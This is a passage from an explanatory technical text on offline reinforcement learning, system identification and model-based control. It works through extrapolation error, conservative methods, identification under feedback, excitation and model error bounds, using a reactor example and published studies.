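A longer log would not fix this either. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that passes through ten states as it wears out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very large log may contain little data about running a badly worn machine. This is normal in safety-critical plants, because good operators avoid the actions whose consequences the learner most needs to know.

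### Extrapolation error in neural networks

Unlike a table, a neural network fitted to the recorded actions also changes its values for actions that were never recorded. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. These values can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum tends to select those that are too high, which is also how maximisation bias arises. The next round of updates then carries the errors into the values of earlier states.

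Fujimoto and colleagues measured the damage with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They trained it offline on three sets of data:

- a million varied transitions, which another DDPG learner had collected while experimenting heavily
- the transitions of a second DDPG learner as it trained, with both learners using the same buffer throughout
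- a million transitions from an expert policy

The offline learner did clearly worse than the policy that collected the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The shared buffer is the most informative case because both learners ran the same algorithm on the same transitions. The only difference was that one of them had chosen the actions, so the data showed that learner's mistakes but not the offline learner's. With the expert's data, the offline learner soon switched from the expert's actions to others that it overvalued.

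This also happened in Atari games, which have discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on data from one policy per game, and the methods did worse than that policy.

### Staying with recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum only over actions the log contains for that state. In the example plant, this leaves low power as the only choice in Hot and gives the correct values, 16.90 and 16.21.

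Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when Q-values are stored in a table and the plant has no randomness, this rule gives a policy at least as good as the one that produced the log, starting from any recorded state. Continuous actions never recur exactly, so their deep version, BCQ, trains a second network to generate actions like those in the log, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. A version of BCQ for discrete actions beat the earlier methods in the Atari comparison.

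Under the rule, one recorded use of an action is enough, which is dangerous when the plant behaves randomly. Suppose an operator tried high power in Hot once and the plant stayed hot, as it does four times in five. In the counted model, that action never causes a trip. Its value is therefore 20, the maximum possible, and the learned policy uses it every time.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues allow the learner to consider every action but lower the values of those with little support in the log. Their method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, adds a penalty to the regression. In its most common form, it minimises

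α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ × average of [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

Both averages are over the log, a is the recorded action, and the sum is over all actions a′ available in s. The second part is the ordinary regression. In the first part, the logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so it is large if any action in that state has a high value. The penalty subtracts the recorded action's value from this, so it lowers the values of the actions that look best and raises the values of those the operators took. The constant α sets the penalty's strength.

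In the example plant, the penalty lowers the entry of 50 for high power in Hot, and no recorded transition raises it again. Once it falls below the entry for low power, the maximum switches to low power, and the inflated values in Normal fall too.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, then with high probability the learned value of a policy is no higher than its true value. A larger log requires a smaller α. To simplify the proof, they assume that the log contains every action in every recorded state, which is not true of the operators' log. The bound also applies to expected reward, so it limits the probability of a trip only to the extent that the reward reflects that probability. In their experiments, policies trained with CQL often obtained two to five times as much reward as those trained with earlier offline methods.

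CQL penalizes an action more heavily the rarer it is in the log. This helps with the single lucky use of high power in Hot, but it also penalizes good actions that operators seldom chose. If operators use high power on only a tenth of their steps in Normal, CQL still finds the optimal policy with α at 0.1, but with α at 1 it learns to use low power everywhere, which is worth 10 instead of 16.90. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list this excessive pessimism and the sensitivity to α as known weaknesses of CQL. Their version uses rewards from several recorded steps at a time, which moves the values closer to those of the policy that produced the log, so a milder penalty is enough.

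Another approach trains several Q-functions on the same log and uses the lowest estimate, because the estimates should differ where data are scarce. This works only if the functions differ to begin with, since ten tables that all start at 50 will all still give 50 where there are no data. Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate functions with a set of plausible values for each state, and report more robust policies when the operators who produced the log were systematically cautious or reckless.

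### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced a method, IQL, that never evaluates an unrecorded action at all. It learns a separate value V(s) for each state, which takes the place of the maximum:

- V(s) is a fit to the Q-values of the recorded actions in s. Each squared error has weight τ if the Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below.
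- Q(s, a) is an ordinary fit to r + γ × V(s′).

When τ is 0.5, V(s) is the average Q-value of the recorded actions. Raising τ moves V(s) towards the highest of those Q-values. If a log contains two actions equally often, with Q-values of 0 and 10, V(s) is 5 when τ is 0.5 and 9 when τ is 0.9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes 0.7 as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and being misled by noise.

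The lopsided weights apply to actions and not to outcomes, which matters for safety. For high power in Hot, the ordinary fit averages the targets of 16.59 and −100 to the correct value of −6.73. Fitting those targets directly with τ at 0.9 would give 13.4, because it would treat a lucky outcome as something the learner could choose.

IQL learns the policy last, by imitating the recorded actions but giving more weight to those with a Q-value above V(s). *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that another constant moves the policy between copying the operators and always taking the best recorded action.

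### Long tasks

These remedies deal with actions missing from the data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether offline methods can solve hard tasks when almost nothing is missing from the data. They generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to set positions. In two others, the arm solves a button puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a large maze.

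They tested four standard methods, and none solved all the tasks. Flow behavioural cloning imitates the log without learning values. The others were IQL, contrastive reinforcement learning (which learns which states tend to follow an action) and SAC+BC, an actor-critic method with a penalty for departing from recorded actions. The table gives success rates with a billion transitions. Its last three rows show methods that shorten the task, which are explained below.

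| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IQL | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Hierarchical behavioural cloning | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |

IQL scored 19% because it reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, did not master the tasks either. The methods generally did well on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the way Park and colleagues collected the data probably didn't cause the failures.

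Park and colleagues attribute the problem to the horizon, the number of steps in a task. Each Q-learning target includes the current estimate for the next state, along with that estimate's error, so errors accumulate over the steps.

They tested this on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the lock opens. They compared an ordinary deep Q-network with one that adds up the rewards of 64 recorded steps before it uses an estimate, which cuts the longest chain from 4,096 links to 64. Both learned from data that covered the whole lock evenly.

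The one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's as the lock grew, and its Q-values were much less accurate, especially far from the goal. Yet the two learners had about the same temporal-difference error. Training runs normally display this error, so an engineer watching it could not tell that the one-step learner's values were wrong. Larger networks and smaller learning rates helped little or not at all.

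Shorter horizons also helped on the robot tasks. Multi-step targets alone raised SAC+BC from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and, with 100 million transitions, from 36% to 91% in the maze. The eight-cube task required a hierarchical policy, in which one part picks an intermediate goal and another part reaches it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines such a policy with multi-step Sarsa values. Still, no method mastered all four tasks. Multi-step targets also assume that the recorded actions were nearly optimal over short stretches, because the summed rewards come from those actions.

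Real logs would be harder to learn from than the data Park and colleagues used. They gave the learners exact states instead of camera images, removed test goals that might need generalisation beyond the data, and collected the data with scripts that pressed buttons and moved cubes at random. Reactor operators don't produce logs of random actions. In a separate post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park argues that current ways of shortening the horizon reduce the problem only by a constant factor, and raises the possibility of learning a model and training inside it.

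A later result on the same tasks partly supports the diagnosis. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) repeatedly split each recorded path in half and learn the values of the shortest pieces first, so a path of 1,024 steps takes ten levels of estimates. Their method reached 93% in the maze and 100% and 87% on the puzzles. When they reversed the order of learning, the maze figure fell to 18%. But the method reached only 5% on the eight cubes, against 15% for SHARSA in the same comparison. The cube tasks are shorter than the maze, so Jeon and Lee conclude that length is not the only difficulty. Their method also assumes a plant without randomness, which excludes most plants that can fail by chance.

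### Checking a policy before use

Before deploying a policy learned from recorded data, an engineer wants to know how it will perform. Off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's value from data recorded under a different policy.

One method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Averaging the weighted rewards gives an estimate of the new policy's reward that is correct on average, if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. The method needs a great deal of data. If the operators chose high power in half of their Normal steps and the new policy always chooses it, only one in 1,024 episodes with ten Normal steps matches the new policy.

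It also fails badly on the policy that uses high power in Hot. The operators chose low power there, so every recorded episode with a decision in Hot gets a weight of zero. The estimate therefore uses only episodes without a decision in Hot, and those contain no trips.

Fitted Q evaluation repeats the regression of fitted Q iteration, but its target uses the value of the new policy's action instead of the maximum value. With the operators' log and the same starting values, it again gives the dangerous policy a value of 44.5, because the entry for the untried action is still at its starting value of 50. Adding Kumar and colleagues' penalty can make the estimate low by design. A low estimate is a good reason to reject a policy or collect more data, but it doesn't show what the untried action would do.

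Before trusting any of these estimates, an engineer should count how often the log contains each action the new policy would take, in similar states. The optimal policy for the example plant passes this check because the operators used high power in Normal and low power in Hot. However, ruling out a trip rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 independent uses of an action without a trip.

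The settings also need checking. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five implementation changes, including a different learning rate and a higher τ, that each cut IQL's total return by 14% to 17%. Researchers can find the best settings by running each policy in a simulator, but running each one on a plant carries the risk that offline learning was supposed to avoid.

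### The first deployment

Offline training cannot trip the plant, but the first deployment can, because the new policy has never been run before. The policy learned from the log with the starting value of 50 would trip the example plant after seven steps on average, two in Normal and five in Hot.

A policy that chooses only recorded actions is safer but can still fail. Kumar and colleagues point out that a learned policy may reach states that are rare or missing in the log. This can happen when the policy combines recorded actions in a new sequence. For example, the log may show the same action whether an operator runs a pump hard for a minute or an hour, but the pump is much hotter after an hour. The plant may also have aged since the log ended.

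Engineers can first run the policy to generate recommendations while operators stay in control. This shows where its output differs from the operators' actions, but not what would have happened if the operators had followed the recommendations.

Continuing to learn after deployment brings back the risks of online learning. Kim and Oh say that performance typically drops when an offline learner starts to train online. Their method avoided the drop on simulated benchmarks, where the only consequence of a drop is lower reward.

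## How is a model identified from recorded data and turned into a controller?

An engineer can use an operating log to fit a model of the plant (system identification) instead of estimating Q-values. This is attractive mainly because a fitted model can predict the effects of actions that aren't in the log. If the plant responds in proportion to its input, the engineer can predict the effect of a large input from a few small ones, whereas each entry in a Q-table needs its own records. But the proportionality is an assumption, and even where it holds, the log may not contain enough information to determine the model.

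### The steps of identification

Take a plant with one continuous state and one input. The state x is the number of degrees by which a reactor is above its target temperature, and the input u is the change in heater power from its usual setting. The next state is

a × x + b × u + w

where w is a small random disturbance. The true values are a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, but the engineer doesn't know them. If u stays at zero, a deviation grows by 10% per step, so the plant is unstable and always needs a controller.

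Identification has six steps:

1. Choose a model structure, here a linear equation with two unknown numbers. Few real plants are linear, but a linear model often works near the usual operating point. Reinforcement learning often uses neural networks or probabilistic models instead.
2. Design an input signal that varies enough to reveal its own effect. Engineers call such variation excitation.
3. Apply the input and record the states that follow.
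4. Fit the unknown numbers to the records, usually by least squares.
5. Validate the model by comparing its predictions with fresh records that played no part in the fit.
6. Bound the error, meaning how far the fitted numbers may be from the true ones.

Least squares picks the a and b that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, Σ (xₖ₊₁ − a xₖ − b uₖ)². With several states and inputs, a and b become matrices A and B. If each column of a matrix M holds one recorded state and input, and the same column of X⁺ holds the state that followed, the solution is

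[A B] = X⁺ Mᵀ (M Mᵀ)⁻¹

Without disturbances, two steps are enough to identify a and b for the reactor. Suppose it starts at x = 1 and the engineer applies u = 1, then u = −1. The state goes to 1.6 and then to 1.26. The records give a + b = 1.6 and 1.6a − b = 1.26, and the only solution is a = 1.1 and b = 0.5.

Disturbances make the estimates uncertain. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) proved error bounds for experiments that start the plant at zero, apply random inputs for a few steps and then start again. Restarting matters for an unstable plant such as the reactor, where a deviation would grow more than a hundredfold in fifty steps without control. In their bound, the error in b is proportional to the size of the disturbances and inversely proportional to both the size of the inputs and the square root of the number of experiments.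 To halve the error, an engineer must run four times as many experiments or make the inputs twice as large.

Guaranteed bounds can be very loose. For the reactor, with 100 experiments and inputs as large as the disturbances, the 95% confidence bound on the error in b is about 7.1, while the typical error is about 0.1.

Dean and colleagues therefore also use the bootstrap to estimate the model's error. They simulate new sets of records from the fitted model, fit a model to each set and measure how much the resulting estimates vary. In their tests, the error estimates were about twice the true errors. They still recommend the proven bounds for critical systems, where success in tests isn't enough.

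### From a fitted model to a controller

Once the engineer has a model, computing a controller takes no further trials. The standard method for a linear plant is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. It minimises the total of q x² + r u² over all future steps, where q sets the penalty on the deviation x from the target and r sets the penalty on the input u.

The solution comes from the Bellman equation. For this plant the lowest possible future cost from state x has the form p x², apart from a constant due to the disturbances, so the equation becomes

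p x² = the smallest value over u of [ q x² + r u² + p (a x + b u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives a controller that multiplies the state by a fixed number, the gain K:

u = K x, with K = −a b p / (r + b² p)

Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives the Riccati equation, p = q + a² p r / (r + b² p), which a computer can solve quickly. With the true a and b and q = r = 1, p is about 3.12 and K is about −0.96. The deviation then shrinks by about 38% at each step.

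If the input is not penalised, so that r is zero, the best gain is −a/b, or −2.2, which brings the reactor to its target in one step. Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analyse this case because its optimal controller is simple.

LQR does not account for limits. If the reactor is 4 degrees too hot, the one-step controller computes u = −8.8. If the heater can change by at most 1 in either direction, the reactor is still 3.9 degrees too hot after one step. Above 5 degrees, the deviation grows by more than the 0.5 per step that the heater can remove, so no controller can bring the reactor back.

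Model predictive control can include such limits. After every step, it replans by choosing the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost among those that meet the limits over the next, say, twenty steps. Replanning also corrects for some of the model's errors, because each plan starts from the measured state rather than the predicted one.

Both methods need values for a and b. The simplest choice is to use the fitted values as if they were exact, which engineers call certainty equivalence or nominal control. This often works well, but it produces the same controller no matter how uncertain the fitted values are.

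Dean and colleagues repeated the whole identification 100 times on a simulated, slightly unstable plant with three states. With 60 experiments of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true plant in about 80 of the 100 cases. In the other cases the calculation still produced a controller, with no sign that it would fail.

### Records made under feedback

Dean and colleagues chose their inputs at random, but an ordinary operating log is recorded while a controller is already running the plant. This can make it impossible to identify a model from the log, however long it is.

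Suppose the reactor has always run under the feedback u = −1.2x. The next state is then (a − 1.2b)x plus the disturbance, so we can learn only that a − 1.2b = 0.5 from the records. The true pair (a, b) = (1.1, 0.5) satisfies this equation, but so do (0.62, 0.1) and infinitely many other pairs, and they all predict the recorded states equally well.

An engineer who settles on (0.62, 0.1) and designs a one-step controller gets a gain of −0.62/0.1 = −6.2. Under the model, this gain would bring the reactor to its target in one step. On the real reactor, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − 0.5 × 6.2 = −2.0. A deviation of 1 degree becomes −2, then 4, then −8, and would pass 1,000 after ten steps if the reactor and heater kept working.

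A gentler design also fails. With q and r both set to 1, LQR for the same model gives a gain of about −0.1, because in the model the plant settles by itself and barely responds to the heater. With this gain, the real deviation grows by about 5% per step.

Validation doesn't catch this mistake if the fresh records come from the same controller, since the wrong model also predicts those perfectly. The problem does show up in the least-squares formula, because the input row of M is −1.2 times the state row, so M Mᵀ has no inverse. But many programs still return the solution with the smallest norm, which here is about (0.205, −0.246). In that model, extra heater power cools the reactor. A one-step controller based on it would turn the heater up whenever the reactor was too hot.

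*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an engineer can identify two parameters when the plant runs without feedback but not with it. Some kinds of feedback do allow identification. If the reactor's controller also used the previous temperature reading, the input would no longer be a fixed multiple of the current state, and the plant's own disturbances would eventually make it possible to identify both a and b. In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for a common class of linear models, no added signal is necessary if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the plant.

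Continuing to learn after deployment doesn't always correct the model either. The pair (1.385, 0.738) also fits the reactor's log, and its LQR gain with q and r at 1 is −1.2, the same as the old feedback gain. A certainty-equivalent controller that started from this pair would keep using the old feedback, and the new data would keep fitting the wrong model. The error worsens performance by only about 4% here, but collecting more data under the same feedback would not remove it.

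### Excitation and its risks

The remedy is to vary the input in some way that the feedback doesn't determine. Running the reactor for a while under u = −x would be enough, because those records give a − b = 0.6. Subtracting a − 1.2b = 0.5 leaves 0.2b = 0.1, so b is 0.5 and a is 1.1.

A small change of gain gives a poor estimate of b, though. If each of the two measured factors, 0.6 and 0.5, could be wrong by 0.02, b could be wrong by 0.2. A larger change would give a better estimate but would move the reactor further from its usual behaviour.

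Engineers more often leave the controller running and add a small probing signal to its output. Hu and colleagues prove that this makes their class of models identifiable whenever the signal is varied enough, or "persistently exciting". A signal is persistently exciting of order n if none of n successive delayed copies of it is a linear combination of the others. A constant signal has order 1, a single sine wave has order 2, and a long random signal has a high order.

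The probing signal disturbs the plant. Hu and colleagues' method chooses each probing value to reduce the expected error of the estimates while keeping the predicted disturbance within user-set limits. If no value meets the limits, the method stops probing until the plant has settled again.

Predicting the disturbance requires the model that the experiment is meant to find. On the reactor under its old feedback, a probing signal between −1 and 1 can shift the temperature by up to 2b, or 1 degree. The model (0.62, 0.1) predicts a shift of at most 0.2 degrees, so an engineer who trusted it could choose a signal five times too strong. Hu and colleagues update their estimates at every step, but the limits are least reliable at the start, when the method has the fewest records.

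Model-based learning can still require exploration. If the existing records don't contain the necessary variation, someone has to create it by exciting the plant. This intervention needs the same safety review as any other.

### Cooling a data centre after three hours of exploration

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google (2018) faced this problem when they wanted to control the fans and water valves of several dozen cooling units on a working server floor. They had plenty of logs from the simple local controllers that already ran the units, but those controllers had kept the floor in too narrow a range of conditions for identification. The controllers held the cooled air a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water. A model fitted to the logs could therefore learn this relationship instead of the effect of the fans and valves, just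 as a model fitted to the reactor's log can't separate the plant from the feedback.

The team collected new data by moving every fan speed and valve setting in a random walk. Each setting had to stay within a range that past operation suggested was safe, and it could change by only a limited amount every 30 seconds, since large changes can wear out the hardware. These rules limited the settings but not the temperatures, so safety depended on the judgement that no combination of permitted settings would overheat the servers.

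Exploration took three hours, or 360 time steps. This was enough because the team used a linear model and included what they knew about the building. Each sensor's reading depended only on nearby units, and identical parts of the floor shared the same parameters. The model used data from the last five time steps. Model predictive control then chose the settings, replanning every 30 seconds.

To check whether exploration had been worthwhile, the team fitted the same kind of model to three datasets and used each model to control the floor for about a day. The costs below cover fan power and water use, in arbitrary units, when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

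| Data used to fit the model | Cost of control |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| A week of logs from the local controllers | 117.9 |
| Three hours under a certainty-equivalent controller, without exploration | 140.4 |

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration, but it produced a worse controller. Data from the certainty-equivalent controller produced the worst controller, even though it covered a wider range of settings than data from the local controllers. Conditions differed somewhat between the days, and the incoming water was warmer during the last test, but the controllers ranked in the same order when the team compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads.

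Compared with the local controllers, the new system could save about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor. Part of the saving came from running slightly closer to the temperature limits. The local controllers were cheaper when the water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded, and they kept temperatures closer to their target. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure would need longer tests.

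Once the controller had settled the floor, new records showed almost no variation and would have far outnumbered the informative ones. The system therefore used a new record to update the model only if the model's prediction for it was off by more than twice the usual error.

### Designing for every model that fits

An engineer can design a controller that works for every model consistent with the data, instead of relying on one fitted model. To do this, Dean and colleagues fit a model by least squares, bound its error, and then look for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over all plants within the bound. The exact worst-case problem is hard to solve, so they solve a simpler, slightly more cautious version.

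Suppose the reactor's fitted values happen to be exactly right, but the engineer knows only that each is accurate to within 0.1. As far as the engineer knows, a could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2 and b anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A gain K is acceptable if a + bK stays between −1 and 1 for all these values, so that every deviation dies out. Any gain between about −3.3 and −0.5 meets this condition.

If the error could be as large as 0.4, a could be as high as 1.5 and b as low as 0.1, and stabilising that plant requires a gain more negative than −5. But a could also be 0.7 and b 0.9, and any gain more negative than about −1.9 would make that plant oscillate with growing amplitude. No single gain stabilises both plants, so the calculation has no solution.

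Robust design can therefore reveal that the data are inadequate. In the tests by Dean and colleagues, the robust method found no controller when the uncertainty was too large, while certainty equivalence returned one regardless. However, when the certainty-equivalent controller did stabilise the plant, it often performed better than the robust ones.

The guarantee holds only if the plant is linear and lies within the error bound. It covers only the finished controller, not the random inputs used to collect the data.

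Every model that fits the log recorded under u = −1.2x has a = 0.5 + 1.2b, so a gain K multiplies the deviation by 0.5 + b(1.2 + K). Since b could be any number, this factor is certain to stay between −1 and 1 only if K is −1.2, so robust design can certify only the controller that was used to record the log.

van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, prove the general result for records without noise. They give an example with two states in which two recorded steps fit infinitely many plants, yet one gain stabilises all of them. Stabilising a plant can thus take less data than identifying it. For LQR, which asks for the best controller and not just a stable one, they show that the data must be essentially rich enough to identify the plant.

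Outside knowledge can replace some of the missing data. If the heater's data sheet shows that b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the same log is enough to certify every gain from about −0.37 to −3.7. This range includes the optimal gain of −0.96 and excludes the disastrous −6.2.

### Predictive control directly from records

An engineer can also skip fitting a and b by using data-driven predictive control, which makes predictions by combining pieces of the recorded data.

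The two recorded steps from the reactor show how this works. In one, x was 1, u was 1 and the next state was 1.6. In the other, x was 1.6, u was −1 and the next state was 1.26. To predict the next state from x = 2 with u = 0, we multiply both records by 2/2.6 and add them. The scaled states add up to 2, the inputs cancel, and the scaled next states add up to 2.2, which is correct.

This works because any weighted sum of a linear plant's trajectories is also a possible trajectory if there are no disturbances. By Willems' fundamental lemma, the records are sufficient if the plant is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer it to any state, and the recorded input is persistently exciting of high enough order. Every possible trajectory of a given length is then a weighted sum of recorded pieces of that length.

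At each step, the controller searches for weights that make the combined trajectory match the inputs and measurements of the last few steps and then continue at the lowest cost within the limits. It applies the first planned input and repeats the search. The method is model-based in the sense used here because the records serve as the model, although it has no table of parameters for an engineer to inspect.

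Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated car that must drive to a target using only position measurements. The car has one input and two states, position and speed. The controller plans 20 steps ahead and matches the 4 most recent measured steps, so the recorded input must be persistently exciting of order 20 + 4 + 2 = 26. Checking this requires 26 delayed copies of the input, all available at 26 or more time points, and therefore at least 51 samples.

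On flat ground, where the car's dynamics are linear, the simulation matched the theory. With 51 samples, the controller drove the car exactly as predictive control with a perfect model would, and more data did not improve its performance. With far fewer samples, it could not find a plan.

This method also needs excitation, which random inputs supplied for the 51 samples. In the reactor's log, every input is −1.2 times the state, so any weighted sum of the inputs is −1.2 times the same weighted sum of the states. From x = 2, the controller could therefore plan only an input of −2.4, which the old feedback would also have applied.

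On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, where the car no longer behaves linearly, the controller needed more data to stabilise it, and some error remained however much data it had. Schoellig and colleagues added penalties that stop the weights from fitting the noise. With well-chosen penalties, the controller performed nearly as well as predictive control with a model that ignored the bumps.

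## What happens when the learned model is wrong?

Reinforcement learning uses a learned model mainly to produce imagined transitions, which can't damage the plant. But Q-learning on transitions sampled from a model converges to the policy that is optimal for the model, according to Sutton and Barto's textbook, quoted in lecture slides from McGill University (2022). How that policy performs on the plant depends on where the model is wrong and whether the policy takes the plant there.

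### Dyna

In 1990, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, joined the two families in a design called Dyna. It applies the same learning rule to real and imagined transitions. The version for Q-learning, Dyna-Q, repeats this loop:

1. Decide whether the next step will be real or imagined.
2. Pick a state. A real step starts from the plant's current state, and an imagined one can start anywhere.
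3. Choose an action.
4. Get the reward and next state from the plant if the step is real, or from the model if it is imagined.
5. If the step was real, update the model with it.
6. Apply the Q-learning update to the transition.

Sutton first tested an actor-critic version of Dyna on a maze of 54 squares. Without imagined steps, each trip to the goal added only about one step to the learned route. With 100 imagined steps per real one, the learner usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

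If the model is a table of recorded outcomes, Dyna does much the same as experience replay. A model that generalises can also predict transitions that nobody recorded, and those predictions may be wrong.

Even a model stored as a table can be misleading. According to Machado's lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, Dyna-Q's standard model assumes that the plant has no randomness. Suppose a learner on the example plant uses high power in Hot once and the plant stays hot. With a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary Q-learning raises the Q-value for high power in Hot from 0 to 1.0. If Dyna-Q then simulates the same step 100 times, the value rises to about 19.9, although the learner has observed the real step only once.

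Sutton also changed the maze during learning, which made the model wrong. When a wall blocked the short path, Dyna-Q found the longer one after about 800 steps, because the results of its real steps kept differing from the model's predictions. When a shortcut opened instead, Dyna-Q did not find it during the experiment. The old route still worked, so no new data showed that the model was out of date.

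Sutton fixed this by adding a bonus of ε√n to the reward for an action last tried n steps ago, where ε is a small constant. The learner then found the shortcut. On the example plant, the same bonus would eventually make the learner try high power in Hot. With ε at 0.1, the bonus exceeds the difference between −6.73 and 16.21 after about 53,000 steps.

### Planning at the moment of decision

Model predictive control can also use a learned model, but only when the controller has to choose an action. Replanning at each step discards the errors in earlier predictions, whereas in Dyna they remain in the Q-values until later updates correct them. But replanning doesn't help with a hazard missing from the model, because every new plan will also fail to account for it.

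Much recent work follows Dyna and trains the policy in advance. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach from Dyna to Dreamer 4, which trains agents for long tasks inside a model learned from recorded data.

### Errors over many imagined steps

An imagined run feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, so small errors can grow. Suppose an engineer estimates the reactor's a as 1.12 when it is really 1.1. With the heater at its usual setting, the predicted deviation is about 2% too large after one step, 20% too large after ten and 146% too large after fifty.

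The simulation lemma limits how much such errors can matter. Take any policy, and let V be its value on the plant and V̂ its value in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2 (1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of any step, and ε_T is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities of any step. If the model's probability of a trip is 0.01 too low, its other next-state probabilities must add up to 0.01 too much, so ε_T is at least 0.02.

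The reward error is divided by 1 − γ and the transition error by (1 − γ)², because a wrong reward affects only the step on which it occurs, while a wrong transition can change every reward after it.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original bound is too pessimistic when γ is close to 1, because it lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step for ever, which soon adds up to more than 100%. They track how much of the probability the plant and the model still share, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. This gives the smallest bound that is always true:

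|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ (1 − ε_T/2))

For a model with correct rewards and an ε_T of 0.02, the two bounds are:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

So even under the tight bound, an error of one percentage point can cause a value error of half the highest possible value when γ is 0.99. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, one system earns a reward of 1 at every step, while the other has a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that earns nothing, which resembles a plant trip. If the first system is the model and the second is the plant, the model omits this hazard.

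The lemma compares one policy in two systems. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy for the model, when run on the plant, falls short of the plant's best policy by at most twice the bound.

These bounds describe the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. Timor and colleagues derived a related bound for plants without randomness and tested it on 525 simulated cases. It held in all of them but was typically about 29 times too large on one benchmark and 286 times too large on the other. It also requires γ L (1 + K) to be less than 1, where L limits how strongly the next state responds to the state and input, and K limits how strongly the controller responds to the state. For the reactor with its optimal gain, this value is 0.9 × 1.1 × 1.96 = 1.94, so the bound does not apply, even though that controller stabilises the reactor.

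The usual precaution is to keep imagined runs short. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a method from 2019, starts each run from a recorded state and adds the imagined transitions to the training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says MBPO uses runs shorter than about ten steps because of the squared term in the lemma.

Short runs rely more on the learned Q-values, which also have errors. When a run ends, the Q-value of its last state estimates all later rewards. With γ at 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps and 8% after 256.

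### Model exploitation

A model can be right on average and still produce a bad policy, because optimisation favours the actions whose value the model overestimates. This problem, called model exploitation, resembles maximisation bias in Q-learning, except that the errors are in the model.

Suppose a plant has ten settings that each cause a trip one time in five, and an engineer has tried each setting five times. Each setting has a 33% chance of getting through its five trials without a trip, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 98%. A model built from these counts gives that setting a trip probability of zero, and a planner that minimizes trips will choose it.

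Testing the model against operators' logs may not reveal the problem, because the test measures the average error only over the states and actions in those logs. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma in which the model's error is averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. For a new policy, these can differ from the ones in the logs, and training in the model steers it towards those where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is.

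Offline, no new data can correct these errors, so a method needs some estimate of where the model is unreliable.

### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the plant behaves randomly (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the engineer has too little data (epistemic uncertainty).

High power in Hot involves both noise and ignorance. Even someone who knows the plant perfectly can't say whether the next step will cause a trip, only that the chance is 0.2, and more data won't reduce this noise. An engineer who has seen nine trips in fifty records is also ignorant of the exact chance. The engineer's estimate of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.054, which would fall to about 0.005 with 5,000 records.

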